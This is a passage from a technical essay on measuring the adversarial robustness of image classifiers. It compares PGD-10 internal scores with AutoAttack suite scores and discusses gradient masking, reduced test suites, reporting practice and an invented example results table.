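The paper's other results allow one of the checklist's tests, a comparison of transferred and white-box attacks. When Luo and colleagues attacked the wide HICAT network with PGD-10 images made on a VGG-16 network, accuracy was 55.64%. White-box PGD-10 left it at 61.87%, so the transferred images apparently lowered accuracy more than images made for the network itself. The same happened with the other four methods in that comparison. White-box PGD-10 may miss many perturbations that fool the network,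 or the transfer test may have used different settings, since the table gives no perturbation limit. AutoAttack's 54.56% is lower than both figures, so the main result doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

### Studies of trends

Hesse and colleagues compare groups among their 326 models, for example to see how a larger training set affects robustness. Their robustness measure uses a geometric mean to average accuracy under two attacks, FGSM and PGD. A model with 40% accuracy under FGSM and 10% under PGD, the stronger attack, would average 20%, twice its accuracy under PGD.

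Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy can also reverse a ranking. A model with 80% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy scores 0.50, while one with 50% and 30% scores 0.60. The ratio shows how much of its accuracy a model keeps under attack, but a user who wants the most correct answers under attack should choose the first model. Hesse and colleagues caution that other ways of measuring the same quality may lead to different conclusions.

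Torp and colleagues use robust accuracy to explain how much networks leak to face reconstruction. They found that defences against reconstruction made networks easier to fool with adversarial examples, and that robust accuracy predicted leakage almost perfectly. Reducing leakage by one point came with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of robust accuracy, depending on the size of the perturbation, a variation that testing at a single perturbation limit would have hidden. With 1,024 images, each score has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, which is precise enough to show a strong trend but not to rank two networks one point apart.

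### Reduced versions of AutoAttack

Wang had a single graphics card and made three cuts to AutoAttack. He tested a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images, ran Auto-PGD for 40 steps instead of 100, and left out FAB. Together these cuts reduce the maximum number of gradient steps from 19 million to about 1 million.

Using fewer images increases the sampling error but does not bias the estimate of robust accuracy. Shortening or removing an attack normally loosens the upper bound on robust accuracy, though omitting FAB probably matters little on ordinary robust networks.

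Wang estimates that his scores are about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. Three of his baseline networks allow a check:

| Network and dataset | Reduced version | RobustBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 74.1% | 73.71% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 71.3% | 70.69% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 42.7% | 42.67% |

The scores are close, but using a different random quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images could easily have changed them by 0.8 points. Subtracting 0.5 therefore wouldn't reliably convert a reduced score into a RobustBench score.

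Wang argues that comparisons between his models remain fair because he runs the same test on all of them. This holds if the reduced test overstates every model's robustness by about the same amount. His new layer makes that doubtful because it disturbs gradients. The layer compares an image's features with typical features for each class, some of which it calculates from the other images in the same batch. A small change to one image can abruptly alter the comparison. He found that an early design appeared robust only because its gradients were masked.

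He therefore added an adaptive attack. It runs Auto-PGD on two substitutes for the defended network, the original classifier and a copy with a smooth version of the new layer, then tests the resulting images on the real network. He also runs Square Attack on the real network. The final score is "the minimum accuracy observed" across the attacks. If this means the lowest of several separate scores, the result could be lower still if an image counted as lost whenever any attack succeeded on it.

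The reported gains over the original networks range from 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points. The smallest gain amounts to ten of 2,500 images. If the two networks disagreed on 5% of the images, the standard error of this gain would be about 0.45 points, so chance could explain it. Chance is unlikely to explain gains of two points or more, but a better attack might still remove them. The largest recent corrections on RobustBench also concerned additions to existing networks.

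### Publishing only the internal score

If a paper reports only a robust accuracy of 54% under PGD-10 on held-out images, that figure is probably too high, usually by several points and occasionally by tens of points. Readers who don't know the gap between PGD-10 and suite scores can't correct for it. Reporting the suite score in a supplement is better than omitting it, but readers may still come away with the wrong number. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports its AutoAttack score, which is nearly nine points below its PGD-50 score, in the supplement.

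Robustness rankings may also be wrong. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) ranked a large collection of network designs under FGSM, PGD, Auto-PGD and Square Attack. Rankings from the same attack at different perturbation limits agreed more closely than rankings from different attacks. Developers who use a single attack to select a design may therefore choose one that resists that attack better than it resists others.

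Gradient masking is especially hard to notice because it makes the internal score look better, as in Li and colleagues' unstable TRADES run. Reporting Square Attack results on the same images would have exposed the masking.

Readers will also compare the score with results from other attacks, which puts careful developers at a disadvantage. In Croce and Hein's survey, Engstrom and colleagues had published a score of 53.29% for their network, and Qin and colleagues, who tested theirs with 180 restarts, had published 52.81%. Under AutoAttack, the Engstrom network scored 49.25% and the Qin network 52.84%, so the more robust network had the lower published score. Carlini and colleagues advise authors to quote the lowest score that any valid attack has produced for an earlier defence, even if the original paper claimed a higher one.

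The people who deploy a model may rely on the score when they decide whether to use it. Suppose a company is choosing between two image filters and expects 30% of its images to come from attackers. The ordinary filter is right on 95% of clean images and 0% of attacked ones. The robust filter is right on 85% of clean images. It scores 55% under PGD-10, but a stronger attack lowers this to 10%:

| Filter | Overall accuracy |
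|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 0% = 66.5% |
| Robust, judged by the internal score | 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 55% = 76.0% |
| Robust, against the stronger attack | 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 10% = 62.5% |

The company would choose the robust filter and end up with more errors. Even an accurate score can mislead, because attackers choose which images to send. If each image has a 54% chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others, an attacker with ten suitable images has a 99.8% chance of succeeding with at least one.

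### The case for a quick attack during development

Developers still need internal scores because they make hundreds of decisions that don't justify running a full suite. PGD-10 on 1,000 images is usually enough to pick a good checkpoint, and it reveals a collapse in FGSM training within an epoch. Using it for routine decisions also reserves AutoAttack for the final test.

A developer can combine both kinds of test at a reasonable cost. For a 200-epoch CIFAR-10 run, the maximum amounts of computation are:

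| Test | Gradient steps | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images after every epoch | 2 million | none |
| AutoAttack on the same images for five shortlisted checkpoints | 9.5 million | 25 million |
| AutoAttack on 10,000 test images, once | 19 million | 50 million |

The attacks in PGD-10 training take 98 million gradient steps. If a query needs a third of the computation of a gradient step, all the tests together would add at most 57% to the computation for those attacks. AutoAttack skips images it has already broken, so for a network with robust accuracy near 50%, the tests would add closer to a third.

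Developers can report some results without running a standardised attack suite. For example, they can say that a bug fix raised PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images from 20% to 50%, as long as they name the attack and the images and don't present 50% as the network's robustness.

### A model results table

The following results are for an invented network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10. The attacker has white-box access and succeeds by causing any wrong label within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The suite score uses the worst result for each image across AutoAttack and PGD-10. The developers then designed an adaptive attack and ran it on the images that the network still classified correctly under both. Standard errors are in percentage points.

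| Item | Result | Sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 49,000 training, 1,000 validation and 10,000 test images | | |
| Selection rule | Highest PGD-10 validation score among 200 checkpoints | | |
| Clean accuracy | 82.4% | 10,000 test images | 0.4 |
| Validation attack: PGD-10, steps of 2/255, one random start | 54.3% | 1,000 validation images | 1.6 |
| Same attack on the test set | 52.9% | 10,000 test images | 0.5 |
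| Suite score | 48.6% | 10,000 test images | 0.5 |
| Suite and adaptive attack combined | 48.2% | 10,000 test images | 0.5 |
| Suite score for two further training runs | 48.3% and 48.9% | 10,000 test images each | 0.5 |

The internal score is 5.7 points above the suite score. Of these, 1.4 points come from the data and from picking the best checkpoint, with a standard error of at least 1.7 points, so they may be due to chance. The other 4.3 points are the attack gap, with a standard error of only 0.2 points. The adaptive attack broke 40 of the 4,860 images that survived the suite. The 48.6% score is suitable for comparing this network with others tested by AutoAttack, and 48.2% is the best available upper bound on its robust accuracy on these images.
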